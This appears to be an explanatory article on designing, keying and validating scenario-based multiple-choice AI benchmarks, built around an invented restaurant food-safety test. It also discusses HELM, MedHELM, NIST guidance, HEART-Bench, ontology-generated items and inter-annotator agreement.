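# Testing General-Purpose AI with Multiple-Choice and Yes-or-No Scenarios

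## What it means to test a model with scenarios and fixed answers

Evaluators often test an artificial intelligence model by describing a situation, asking a question that has one correct answer on record, and counting how often the model gives that answer. Most of the models tested are large language models, programs that take in text and produce text. Developers and regulators use the scores when deciding whether a model is safe to release, and companies use them when considering whether to hand a job over to a model.

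A small invented example shows the parts of such a test. Suppose that someone wants to know whether a model can advise restaurant staff on what to throw away after a refrigerator fails. One question might look like this:

> The walk-in refrigerator at a restaurant broke down overnight. According to the temperature log, a tray of cooked rice rose above 41°F (5°C) at 11 p.m. and stayed above it until the manager arrived at 7 a.m. The rice looks and smells normal.
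>
> What should the staff do with the rice?
>
> - A. Reheat it until it steams, then serve it
> - B. Taste a little, and keep it if it tastes normal
> - C. Throw it away
> - D. Chill it again and serve it the same day

The same situation also supports a yes-or-no question: "Should the staff throw the rice away?" The correct answer is yes.

The account of the broken refrigerator is the scenario, a described situation with one or more questions about it. Each scored question is an item. The part of an item before the options is its stem, and the answer recorded as correct, here C, is the key. Options A, B and D are distractors, wrong answers meant to look plausible. Good distractors tend to come from mistakes that people really make. Iowa DIAL, the state agency that inspects restaurants in Iowa, tells them never to taste food to find out whether it is safe, which suggests that some cooks do.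 The yes-or-no version has no option for tasting the food, so an author who wants to know whether the model would make that mistake has to write a separate question about it.

The answer key needs to rest on some authority, which here is a published rule. North Carolina's health department, NCDHHS (2025), tells restaurants to discard any food that needs temperature control for safety once it has been above 41°F for more than four hours. Iowa DIAL sets the same limit and lists cooked rice among the foods it covers. The rice in the example was above 41°F for eight hours.

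The scenario specifies eight hours so that two different food-safety rules give the same answer. The US government's chart *Refrigerated Food and Power Outages* lists cooked rice under "discard" after two hours at or above 40°F, so an eight-hour breakdown exceeds both its limit and that of the four-hour rule. After three hours, the cook would have to throw the rice away under the chart but not yet under the four-hour rule. The rules also change with time and place. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes a model Food Code that state and local regulators use in writing their own rules, and it issued a new edition in 2026. Anyone who keeps a test like this in use has to keep checking its answer key.

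A program usually gives the exam. It pastes the scenario, the stem and the options into a prompt, adds an instruction to reply with a single letter, sends the prompt to the model and reads the letter that comes back. The model gets one point if the letter matches the key and none otherwise. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) call this measure "exact match" in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, the paper that introduced the HELM benchmark. They describe two ways of presenting a multiple-choice item to a model. The program can show all the options at once, as above, or it can present each option separately, compare the probabilities the model assigns to them and count the most probable one as the model's choice.

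A score always depends on such details of how the question is asked, as well as on the model. HELM's prompts include five solved examples before the real question, and Liang and colleagues warn that small differences in prompts of this kind could move one model's accuracy on one dataset from 30% to 80%. That was true of the models of 2022, and the size of the effect may well have changed since.

The full invented test has 200 items, five for each of 40 scenarios. A model that gets 170 right scores 85%, but it is much less clear what one can conclude from that score.

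### Testing a model that has no single job

Testing was easier to define for older kinds of software. A spam filter has one job, so it can be tested by giving it messages it has not met before and counting its mistakes. A general-purpose AI model has no single job. The European Commission, quoting the European Union's AI Act, describes it as a model "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", which other companies can build into many different products. Nobody can list everything people will do with it, and its developer probably never thought about restaurant refrigerators, for example. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that people think of some tasks only once the technology exists. Bommasani, Liang and Lee argue in *Language Models are Changing AI* that because no benchmark can cover every use, a benchmark's makers should say openly which uses they have left out.

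Evaluators therefore test the model through use cases. A use case is a particular use of a model by particular people for a particular purpose, such as a shift manager asking what to throw away before the restaurant opens. A capability is something the model can do, such as applying a written rule to a messy set of facts. The shift manager's question requires several capabilities, because the model has to know the four-hour rule, work out the elapsed time from a log and tell which foods the rule covers. Applying a written rule is also useful in other use cases, such as helping a tax clerk. A good score on the refrigerator items is direct evidence about the use case at most, and any claim about the capability needs further argument.

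The manager may also be consulting a system built around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat interface, web access and other parts. A restaurant chain might build a system that looks up the local food code before it answers. That system could do better than the model's 85%, or worse if the lookup returned the wrong state's code.

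HELM turns a use case into something a program can run. "A scenario instantiates a desired use case for a language model," Liang and colleagues write. They specify the use by its task, domain and language, such as answering questions about clinical notes that doctors recently wrote in English. They then represent it with a list of instances, each with an input and a set of possible answers marked to show which are correct. They acknowledge that practical use cases involve other factors, but the model is tested only on the list, so whatever the list leaves out cannot affect the score.

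HELM uses "scenario" to mean a whole list of test items, which can confuse a newcomer. For example, the anatomy questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam that spans many subjects, make up one scenario. *VHELM* (2024), the counterpart of HELM for models that read images as well as text, keeps this usage and describes a dataset as "sometimes synonymous with the scenario". In ordinary speech, a scenario is one situation, like the breakdown with the tray of rice. The refrigerator test is therefore one scenario in HELM's sense but 40 in the ordinary sense. From here on, "scenario" has its ordinary meaning, and "scenario set" means all the scenarios that together represent a use case.

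### Capability evaluations and their neighbours

The refrigerator test is a capability evaluation, meaning that it tests what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) divides the tasks in such evaluations by the form of the response. In a closed-ended task the model chooses an answer from a fixed set of options, while in an open-ended task it has to produce something new. Multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions are closed-ended.

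Other kinds of tests measure other things, and much of the dispute over what benchmark scores mean comes from mixing them up. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* lists several of these other tests. It is guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which nine countries and the European Union work on shared methods for testing AI. Propensity evaluations measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as giving in when the manager complains about the cost of the wasted food. In red-teaming, testers attack a system to find its weak points, perhaps by trying to talk it into approving spoiled chicken. Agentic evaluations give the model tools and a longer job, such as fetching the sensor log, working out what has spoiled and ordering replacements. Human uplift studies compare how well people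 do a task with and without the model's help.

These kinds of test overlap. An agentic evaluation also measures what a model can do, only over more steps. A capability score also reflects a model's tendencies, even if the evaluator doesn't want it to. For example, a model that knows the four-hour rule but declines to give food-safety advice scores zero on the rice item, the same as a model that doesn't know the rule. In its guidance, the network asks evaluators to experiment with prompts and settings before they record a final score, partly so that they don't mistake an unwilling or badly prompted model for an incapable one. They should run those experiments on different items from the ones used for the final score, since otherwise they may only be tuning the prompt to those items.

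### From a score to a conclusion

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adopts the view of Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, that validity is a feature of how people interpret or use a score, not of the test by itself. On this view, we can't say whether the refrigerator test is valid without saying how its score will be interpreted or used. The model's 85% might be good evidence that it would do well on another 200 items by the same author, but poor evidence that a restaurant can stop training its staff.

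Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that a benchmark result rarely supports an important claim in one step. He draws partly on the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction, that a set of observations always fits more than one generalization. Reynolds's example is legal work, but the same problem applies to questions about storing food. A model that gets 170 refrigerator items right may understand food safety, or it may only be good at comparing a number of hours with a limit. It may also lean towards the most cautious-sounding option, which would score well if most of the correct answers were "throw it away". All three explanations could fit that score, but they predict different answers to a manager who asks whether to throw out a block of Cheddar, which the federal chart says to keep. Another thousand items of the same kind might not distinguish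 between them.

To get from "the model scored 85%" to "the model can do this", then, someone has to defend a series of claims:

1. The keys are right. Throwing the rice away really is the correct answer, and the other 199 keys are just as sound.
2. The model got the items right by the ability that the author meant to test, and not by a habit such as picking the most cautious option.
3. Choosing an option reflects what the model could do unaided. A real manager will not supply four possible answers, one of them correct.
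4. The items represent the use case. The 40 breakdowns resemble the ones that restaurants have, in the foods involved, the length of the failure and the quality of the records.
5. The use case represents a broader capability, so that success with refrigerators says something about food safety in general, or about applying safety rules.
6. The test resembles real use, in which a hurried cook may leave out when the power failed, misread the reply or argue with it.

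Strong evidence for one claim does not make up for weak evidence for another. An evaluator who is 90% confident of each of the six claims, given that the earlier ones hold, should be only about 53% confident (0.9⁶) that all six hold. These figures are again invented, and real evidence is seldom so easy to quantify, but fairly high confidence in each claim can still leave considerable doubt about whether all six are true.

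This arithmetic assumes that the steps connect, but Reynolds points out that they may not. Good evidence for each of two steps supports the combined inference only if the conclusion of the first is the starting point of the second. He would have evaluators check whether both steps concern the same object, population, conditions, outcome and period. Suppose the refrigerator test covers a bare model, and a restaurant chain separately runs a careful trial of a chatbot whose advice a supervisor reviews. Even if both studies are sound, they do not show that the test score predicts how the chatbot will perform, because nobody has compared the two. The trial alone may be enough for the chain, in which case it does not need the test score.

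This has gone wrong in practice. Vendors of AI legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations (invented or false statements) because the tools drew their answers from retrieved documents. Magesh and colleagues (2025), whom Reynolds cites, found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. The vendors had treated a plausible argument about how the tools worked as a finding about what the tools produced.

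Not everyone who reads a score needs all six claims to be true. A chain that cares only about refrigerators doesn't need the claim about a broader capability, but a developer who announces that its model "understands food safety" depends on it entirely.

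## From a use case to a set of scenarios

Restaurant refrigerators can fail in many more ways than the 40 that the refrigerator test has room for, so its author settles much of what the score can mean before testing any model. The author first defines the purpose of the test and its construct, which is the ability the test should measure. The author then lists the situations that occur in real use and decides how many items each kind gets. After these steps, the author writes the stems and distractors, which go through review, a pilot and revision.

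### Purpose and construct

Suppose a restaurant chain with branches in North Carolina and Iowa is deciding whether to try out a model as an adviser to its shift managers. The test's author can then rely on the four-hour rule, which both states use, and include only foods that restaurants stock. The test also has to detect both a model that advises managers to throw away good food and one that advises them to serve spoiled food, because either mistake would harm the chain. A health department using the same scenarios might care only about the spoiled food.

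The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) puts this step first in NIST AI 800-2, its January 2026 draft guidance on automated benchmarks. The draft is mainly for technical staff at organizations that evaluate AI systems, as NIST explains in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, Smith (2026) reports that the draft advises evaluators to record how they will use the measurements and which capability or construct they want to assess. For each benchmark they choose, they should also document what it measures and whether that is what they want to know or only a proxy for it. The refrigerator test is a proxy because it measures choices among written options, while the chain wants to know about advice to a manager at seven in the morning.

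The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science discusses the construct in more detail in its July 2026 guidance. It asks evaluators for a precise operational definition of what they will count as showing the ability. They should state the scope and acknowledge what they have excluded. If the construct has several components, they should measure each one separately, or at least make sure that one does not distort the measurement of another. They should also explain how the chosen tasks follow from the definition.

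For the refrigerator test, the definition might read: "Given a written account in English of a refrigerator failure at a restaurant, the model picks the action that the four-hour rule requires for a named food." Freezers, hot food, photographs and back-and-forth conversation are all outside it. The ability has several components, so every scenario carries the same five questions:

1. How long was the food above 41°F?
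2. Does the four-hour rule cover this food?
3. What should the staff do with it?
4. A cook gives a reason for keeping the food or throwing it away. Is it a good reason?
5. Which missing fact, if any, does the manager need before deciding?

With 40 scenarios, each component gets 40 items. If a model often fails the third question, its answers to the first two may show whether it got the hours or the food wrong.

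A definition like this also limits what anyone can claim from the results. NIST gives the example of evaluators who announce a finding about "mathematical reasoning" when their benchmark measured accuracy at answering maths problems. The chain would make the same mistake if it reported its 85% as a score for food-safety judgement.

An evaluator can run a test flawlessly and still measure the wrong construct. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil rights organization, applied the NIST draft to a test of whether language models steer home buyers by race when they recommend houses. It concluded in its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that the highest-stakes decisions were about what to measure and why. For example, an evaluator could carefully check whether each recommended house suits the buyer's budget and learn nothing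 about steering.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, recommends that evaluators treat reliability as an objective in its own right. It points out that an AI agent with 70% accuracy may always fail the same tasks, or may fail different ones each time. A restaurant chain could work around the first kind of failure by telling managers not to ask about certain foods, but it would struggle to work around the second. If consistency matters to the chain, it has to ask the model each question several times. The Princeton researchers used five runs per task.

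Neither piece of guidance explains how to write a test. The network says that its document does not cover how evaluators should build their own evaluations, and it assumes that they will pick existing ones. The corresponding part of NIST AI 800-2 is also about selecting benchmarks. NIST came closer in August 2026 with another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which sets out a four-stage method for designing a customized assessment (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). According to an article in Corporate Compliance Insights, an organization using the framework first states its objectives, then determines what to measure and how. The framework is for planning a whole assessment, which may combine several kinds of test. Existing benchmarks are more useful for learning how to choose situations and write questions.

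### Choosing what to cover

To build HELM, Liang and colleagues first laid out the possible combinations of task, domain and language, then chose which ones to turn into scenario sets. They weighed coverage (such as different varieties of English), value (such as applications that people use directly) and feasibility, given their limited engineering time. The 16 core scenario sets cover six tasks and are all in English.

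"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" also has a second grid, which pairs each of the 16 sets with seven kinds of metric, including accuracy, fairness and efficiency. The aim was to measure all 112 combinations, and the paper covers 98 of them, or 87.5%.

Starting with a grid makes gaps visible. HELM's grid shows that every language except English is missing, whereas readers can't tell from a collection of datasets what its makers passed over. Liang and colleagues also name specific gaps, such as question answering in neglected English dialects, and devote a section of their paper to what HELM lacks. But a grid shows gaps only along the dimensions its makers thought of. HELM's grid has no dimension for how hurried the user is, for instance, so it doesn't show that hurried users are missing. The 87.5% is also a share of the combinations that Liang and colleagues selected, and doesn't measure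 what share of real uses HELM covers.

In *MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to medicine. They drafted a list of 98 tasks in 21 subcategories and five categories, and had 29 clinicians review it. The clinicians sorted the subcategories into the categories, matching the draft 96.7% of the time. They rated the list's comprehensiveness at 4.21 out of 5 on average and made 107 comments. The revised list has 121 tasks in 22 subcategories, from writing progress notes to identifying billing codes.

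The 96.7% shows that the headings are clear, but not whether the list is complete. The comprehensiveness rating and the comments are better evidence of completeness, and the growth from 98 tasks to 121 suggests that the review improved the list. Even so, clinicians who read a finished list may not notice what is missing, and a completeness rating does not measure how much of a working day each task takes up.

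Bedi and colleagues then assembled 35 benchmarks, 17 of which already existed, so that each of the 22 subcategories had at least one. Fifteen subcategories have exactly one. The "full coverage" they report therefore applies to the subcategories, not to the 121 tasks. Of the 35 benchmarks, 22 (63%) have fixed answers and 13 require free text. The 63% is a share of benchmarks, so it doesn't measure the proportion of medical tasks that have fixed answers. Not all the fixed-answer benchmarks are ordinary multiple-choice tests. In one, the model assigns billing codes to a clinical note by choosing from a long official list.

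In HELM's terms, the whole refrigerator test fills a single cell: advice on what to discard, in restaurants, in English. Its author needs to divide that cell along further dimensions. To find them, the author might read inspection reports and ask shift managers about the last time a refrigerator failed and what made the decision hard. Suppose five difficulties keep coming up. The content table, whose numbers are all invented, shows how many scenarios each difficulty gets and the right answer to the third question.

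| Main difficulty | Discard | Keep | Check a fact first | Scenarios | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: complete log, nowhere near the limit | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| Time close to four hours | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| Two refrigerators with different logs | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| A food that people often misjudge | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| A gap in the record | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 40 |
| Total | 18 | 18 | 4 | 40 | 200 |

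The columns keep a model from scoring well just by being cautious. If it answered "throw it away" every time, it would get only 18 of the 40 decisions right. Some of the "keep" scenarios in the second row involve food that has been too warm for three and a half hours. The four-hour rule and the federal chart conflict in these cases, so the stems have to specify which one applies.

The choice to give each row eight scenarios affects the score. Suppose that the model's 170 correct answers, an overall score of 85%, break down by row as 39, 33, 36, 35 and 27 out of 40. It scores 97.5% where the log is complete and the answer obvious, but 67.5% where the record has a gap. In a chain with old equipment, half of all failures might leave a gap in the record, a fifth be straightforward, and the other three kinds make up a tenth each. Weighting the rows to match these proportions gives a score of about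 79%. For a chain with good sensors, where six failures in ten are straightforward and the other four kinds make up a tenth each, the same answers give about 91%.

Equal rows are still reasonable if the author wants to learn about each difficulty. A test that copied the second chain's pattern would have only four scenarios about gaps in the record, too few to learn much about the model's weakest point. The author can keep the rows equal and publish the score for each, so that readers can apply their own weights.

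### Writing stems and wrong answers

With the table settled, the author writes a scenario for each place in it. A first draft often leaves out something that the author knows and the reader doesn't:

> The power went out at a restaurant last night. In the morning the chicken was at 45°F. Can the staff still use it?

The author has recorded "no" as the key with a six-hour failure in mind, but the draft doesn't mention the six hours. If the chicken passed 41°F at half past six, it is well within the limit at seven. The 45°F might be the temperature of the meat or of the air around it, which warms up sooner. "Use" is also vague, since staff can throw chicken away, cook it or serve it. A model that answered "it depends how long it was warm" would be right but would get no point.

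A repaired version supplies the missing facts:

> A restaurant in North Carolina lost power overnight. A probe in a tray of cooked chicken shows that the meat rose above 41°F (5°C) at 1 a.m. It stayed above 41°F until the manager arrived at 7 a.m., when it was at 45°F (7°C).
>
> What should the staff do with the chicken?
>
> - A. Cook it again until it steams, then serve it
> - B. Chill it quickly and serve it the same day
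> - C. Throw it away
> - D. Keep it, because 45°F is only slightly too warm

The key, C, now follows from the text and a published rule. But the revision also makes the scenario easier, since a real manager may well not have a probe in the chicken or know when it got warm. The author can still use the vaguer first draft by moving it to the "check a fact first" column and asking what the manager needs to find out. That question tests whether the model notices that the time is missing.

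Each distractor in the repaired item represents a mistaken belief. Someone who picks A thinks that heating food cancels the hours it spent warm. Someone who picks B thinks that chilling it restarts the time limit, and someone who picks D treats the limit as approximate. Authors can find such beliefs in inspection reports and managers' stories, or by asking some kitchen staff the question without options and collecting their wrong answers. If the author records which belief each distractor represents, the results show what kinds of mistakes a model makes across scenarios as well as how many.

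### Review, pilot and revision

At least two kinds of reviewer should read the drafts, because they notice different faults. A food inspector can check that the rule gives the recorded answer, and a shift manager can tell the author that nobody keeps a log like the one in scenario 12. The author also needs a way to settle disagreements about the recorded answers and a measure of how often reviewers agree.

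The author then runs a pilot to see how people and models read the questions. Suppose twelve shift managers try eight scenarios, and nine of them miss the same question about two refrigerators. The author asks why and learns that they took "the unit" to mean a freezer mentioned earlier. That item needs rewording. If the nine had instead believed that chilling resets the clock, the item would have revealed a real misconception and should stay. The error rate would be the same in both cases, so the author has to ask people for their reasons.

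Someone should also read what the models wrote. NFHA scored its housing test automatically, but people checking the raw data found invented content and faults in the prompt template. A template that left out the temperature log, for instance, would lower every model's score on the refrigerator test, and an author who saw only the scores might conclude that the scenarios were hard.

Running the scenarios on current models also shows whether the test has a useful range of difficulty. The international network warns that benchmarks that are too easy or too hard don't help compare models. If the test is too easy, it is better to write harder scenarios for the same cell of the content table, keeping the proportions the same, than to delete the ones current models get right. Deleting those would leave a set that no longer matches the table, and the test couldn't show that a new model had started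 to get straightforward scenarios wrong.

### Where the content comes from

Exams are the easiest source to use, since they come with questions, options and keys. They also dominate the testing of medical AI. Bedi and colleagues cite a review in which about 64% of healthcare evaluations dealt only with licensing exams and diagnosis, while 5% used real patient records. Those records have ambiguities, contradictions and private shorthand that exam writers remove. Models had reached about 99% on MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, but the nine models tested in 2025 averaged 53% to 63% on MedHELM's administrative tasks. The gap shows that a near-perfect exam score was a poor guide to performance on administrative work, though exam questions and billing codes differ in too many ways for it to measure the effect of real records alone. An exam for food handlers would have the same weakness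 in the refrigerator test. It might cover the maximum safe temperature, but probably not how to read a log with a gap in it.

Questions and records from actual users show what people leave out and how they phrase things. They seldom come with a correct answer, so someone has to work one out later, perhaps without the facts. They also come only from people who thought to ask. If a chain collected its managers' messages to a chatbot, it would miss the manager who judged the rice by its smell instead of asking. Privacy is another obstacle. Bedi and colleagues withheld 14 of their datasets, partly to protect privacy and partly to keep them out of models' training data.

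Experts can fill the cells that records leave empty, such as a rare but dangerous combination of foods. But because they know which facts matter, they tend to include them, which makes invented situations tidier than real ones. Models can produce scenarios in any quantity, but those scenarios need checking. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two models write conversation scenarios about grief, loneliness and five similar subjects, 30 for each. A judge model scored every scenario on several quality criteria, and the researchers kept only those that scored at least 3 on all of them. They graded the replies with a rubric because emotional support has no answer key, but multiple-choice scenarios could be filtered the same way. A judge model can remove incoherent stories with little human effort, but if it makes the same assumptions about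 what grieving people say as the models that wrote the scenarios, it will pass some that a bereavement counsellor would find false.

Many recent projects combine these sources. Two from 2026 show how differently people and software can divide the work.

### HEART-Bench: experts draft, a model expands

*HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can tell how a fictional character would respond to a situation. It has 11 characters with distinct personalities, each with 1,000 invented memories. In the main test, the model sees the character's occupation, some of the memories, a scenario and four possible responses, but not the description of the character's personality.

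All the characters face the same 64 scenarios. Experts wrote a short summary of each by hand, with eight for each stage of life from childhood to the late forties. They used DIAMONDS, a psychological scheme with eight dimensions, including duty, adversity and deception, to cover different kinds of situation. Claude Opus 4.6 then expanded each summary into a fixed format with background data, a setting, the story so far and an event that calls for a response. Two psychology researchers with doctoral-level training reviewed the results for plausibility and coverage.

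For each character and scenario, models from three families proposed responses, and experts chose, edited or rewrote one as the correct answer. They dropped 31 of the 704 character-scenario pairs, which left 673 items. The wrong options in each item are the correct answers for other characters facing the same event, so every option is a sensible thing for somebody to do, and the model has to pick the one that suits this character. In one item about an injustice in the community, all four characters file the same complaint and differ only in how they go about it.

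Peng and colleagues had three experts who had not worked on the benchmark answer 176 items without seeing the keys. All three chose the keyed response on 157 items, two of the three did on the rest, and the researchers changed no keys. Without any memories, the 16 models tested scored between 24.5% and 29.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the scenario and options alone reveal little about the keyed response. With the character's memories, the best model scored 64.9%. When the researchers supplied another character's memories instead, average accuracy fell to 23.5%. These results are good evidence that answering the items correctly depends on the right character's memories, as intended.

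Another worry was that the keys might favour Gemini models, which had proposed 497 of the 673 keyed responses and also scored best. Peng and colleagues therefore compared scores by the origin of the key. With memories, the Gemini models led by 18 points even on items whose keys came from other families. Their lead was 3.7 points larger on items whose keys came from Gemini models (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 8.7). Some favouritism might exist, but it can't explain most of the lead.

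None of these checks compares the benchmark with real people. Two reviewers can call a scenario plausible without knowing how often anything like it happens, and experts can agree about a fictional character who behaves unlike any real person. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that answers based on observed human behaviour would provide stronger validation. One model also expanded all 64 summaries, so any patterns in its storytelling may appear throughout the set.

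### Items from a formal ontology

*Ontology-Grounded, Reasoner-Verified Benchmarks for Evaluating LLM Reasoning in Scientific AI* (Vaidya, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to produce questions without any human writers. The questions come from an ontology, a description of a field's concepts in a logical language that software can process. An ontology contains statements of the form A ⊑ C, meaning that everything of kind A fits description C. In an ontology for materials science, for example, one statement defines a grain boundary as having exactly two members, each a crystal with an angle of misalignment. The question asks which option best describes A, and C is the correct answer.

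To make distractors, a program changes one part of C. It may raise or lower a number by one, replace "exactly two" with "some", or swap a concept for a broader, narrower or neighbouring one. A reasoner, which is software that works out what follows from a set of logical statements, then compares each altered description C′ with the original. If C′ is equivalent to C, or is a more specific description that also holds for A, the program discards it as another correct answer. It sorts the others into four types. A bicycle makes an easier example than a grain boundary. Let the key be "has exactly two wheels":

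| Type of distractor | Bicycle example | True of every bicycle? | Share in the pizza, materials and disease ontologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Has exactly three wheels | No | 43.5%, 1.2%, 1.9% |
| Possible but not implied | Has exactly two wooden wheels | No | 20.2%, 61.4%, 45.7% |
| Weakening | Has at least one wheel | Yes | 35.1%, 36.8%, 52.3% |
| Incomparable | Has a saddle | Yes | 1.2%, 0.7%, 0.1% |

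A language model then turns the logical expressions into readable English and writes a stem that mentions a setting, such as the study of a metal's structure. The stem may not contain important words from the options, since these could hint at the key. Another model scores each finished item from 1 to 5 for clarity, relevance and faithfulness to the logic, and the program drops items that average below 3. Vaidya and colleagues produced 112, 2,491 and 15,216 items from the three ontologies. A team of experts could not write 15,000 items as cheaply. Because each distractor has a type, wrong answers also show what sort of error a model tends to make.

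Vaidya and colleagues describe every distractor as formally verified to be incorrect, but by their own definitions the last two types in the bicycle table are true of the thing in question. A bicycle does have at least one wheel. The key is the only correct answer if the question asks for the *best* description and the reader takes "best" to mean "most specific". In the disease ontology, more than half of the distractors depend on that reading. The models tested scored between 41.1% and 76.8%, and some of their errors may have been true statements that were less specific than the key. Incomparable distractors are rare, but that reading doesn't rule them out, because "has a saddle" is neither more nor less specific than "has exactly two wheels".

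In a small human check, one expert scored 20 of the materials items and gave them 3.33 on average, compared with 4.0 from the judge model. Vaidya and colleagues take this as support for using the judge as a filter, but the two scores for each item differed by 1.33 points on average, which is a lot on a five-point scale with a cut-off of 3. Averaging the criteria also hides problems. The disease items scored only 2.27 for relevance to their field, but their overall average was 3.36, mostly because they scored 4.80 for faithfulness to the logic.

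Another limit is that the reasoner can confirm only that an answer follows from the statements in the ontology, not that those statements are true or cover what matters in practice. With the four-hour rule in logical form, a program could generate thousands of refrigerator items without an arithmetic error. But it would generate none about a manager who doesn't know when the power failed, unless a person had described that situation first.

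## How the correct answers are decided

Before a program can mark anything, someone has to decide that throwing the rice away is the correct answer. An annotator is a person or model that attaches such judgements, or labels, to an item. The key is the most important label but seldom the only one. For the rice item, whoever wrote the refrigerator test might also record why each distractor is wrong, how hard the item is, whether a real restaurant would ever face the situation, and which row of the content table the item belongs to.

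Different labels call for different annotators. The author knows what the question was supposed to mean, so they are the least likely to notice another way of reading it. Outsiders such as the food inspector and the shift manager are more likely to notice one. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, can say which answer seems natural to ordinary people, but most of them won't know the four-hour rule. Models can label thousands of items in an afternoon. The share of people who get an item right is usually a better guide to its difficulty than anyone's opinion.

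Some test makers collect several kinds of label for each question. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of those contributors explain that each question had to come with its answer, a detailed solution, its subject, and its writer's name and institution. A reviewer who later doubts the answer can check the solution for a mistake in the reasoning.

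### From separate labels to one key

The usual procedure begins with blind labelling, in which at least two annotators answer each item without seeing the author's key or each other's answers. Someone who sees "C" beside a question may start looking for reasons C is right.

The author then compares the answers. If both inspectors would throw the rice away, and that matches the key, the item passes. If one of them would keep it, an adjudicator, usually a more experienced third person, reads both sets of reasons and works out why they disagreed. If the inspector misread 11 p.m. as 11 a.m., for example, the key stands. If the stem omits when the rice got warm, the author rewrites it and has new annotators label it blind. If the adjudicator can't resolve the disagreement, the author removes the item or sets it aside.

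Removing disputed items can unbalance a test, just as removing easy ones can. In the refrigerator test, annotators would probably disagree most about scenarios with a gap in the record. An author who deleted every disputed item would lose much of that row, and the remaining test would be easier than the job.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that all 200 refrigerator items ask only whether to discard or keep a food, and that two inspectors label them blind. These are their invented results:

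| | Second inspector: discard | Second inspector: keep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First inspector: discard | 90 | 25 | 115 |
| First inspector: keep | 15 | 70 | 85 |
| Total | 105 | 95 | 200 |

They agree on 160 items, or 80%. But two people who tossed coins would also agree on about half the items, so 80% is less impressive than it looks. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, discounts the agreement one would expect by chance:

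κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.80, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each inspector used the two labels as often as before but assigned them at random. The first inspector answers "discard" on 57.5% of items and the second on 52.5%, so by chance both would choose "discard" on 0.575 × 0.525 ≈ 0.302 of them. Both would choose "keep" on 0.425 × 0.475 ≈ 0.202. The sum is pₑ ≈ 0.504, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504) ≈ 0.60. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, so the inspectors achieved about 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

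The author will learn more from the 40 disagreements than from the 0.60. In 25 of them, the first inspector wants to discard the food, so that inspector may be applying a stricter rule.

Kappa can also reveal that a high rate of agreement means very little. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) built 1,072 scenarios, each a simulated job, to test whether AI agents act safely. A model wrote 960 of them. Two students with backgrounds in AI each rated 160 of the model's scenarios from 1 to 5 on realism, on the quality of the simulated tools, and on whether the scenario matched its risk category. A student passed a scenario if they gave it at least 3 on all three ratings. The students' pass-or-fail decisions agreed on 147 of the 160 scenarios, or 91.9%, well above the inspectors' 80%.

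However, 307 of the 320 individual judgements were passes and 13 were fails. There were also 13 disagreements, so the two annotators never failed the same scenario. They would have agreed about as often if they had assigned their fails at random, so kappa is zero or slightly below.

The two annotators passed nearly every scenario. Careful annotators would do the same with a good set, so this doesn't show that the scenarios are bad, but it also gives no reason to think that either annotator could recognize a bad one. Each spent two hours, or about 45 seconds per scenario. A more informative check would mix in some scenarios with deliberate faults and count how many each annotator caught.

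A high kappa doesn't guarantee that the keys are correct. Suppose both inspectors learned from the same teacher that the four-hour rule doesn't cover cooked rice. They would label every warm tray of rice "keep", agree perfectly and be wrong every time. A third inspector from the same course wouldn't notice the error, but checking Iowa's list of covered foods would reveal it. Agreement is good evidence that people read a question the same way, but the key needs a basis other than the annotators' shared habits.

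### How GPQA's makers checked their questions

GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, shows how much work the full procedure can take. According to a post by one of its makers on an NYU website, an expert wrote each question, and another expert in the same field tried to answer it and gave feedback. The writer could then revise the question once before a further expert tried it. Three skilled non-experts also attempted it with access to the web. Their attempts tested the question's difficulty rather than its key, since a question didn't need an expert if someone without the training could find the answer online.

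The post gives a rough budget of 30 minutes for writing a question, 15 for each of the two expert checks and 20 for each of the three non-expert checks. That is two hours per question, at almost $100 an hour. The non-experts actually spent more than 35 minutes on average, partly because they earned large bonuses for correct answers. The dataset cost about $120,000 to produce, not counting the salary of the post's author.

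On the full set of questions, the checking experts chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. The other 35% could be due to faulty questions or to the experts' own mistakes. GPQA reviewed all the experts' comments and found that in a quarter of the mismatches, the expert had admitted or described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases in the writer's favour raises agreement to about 74% (65% plus a quarter of 35%), so up to 26% of the questions might still have been faulty.

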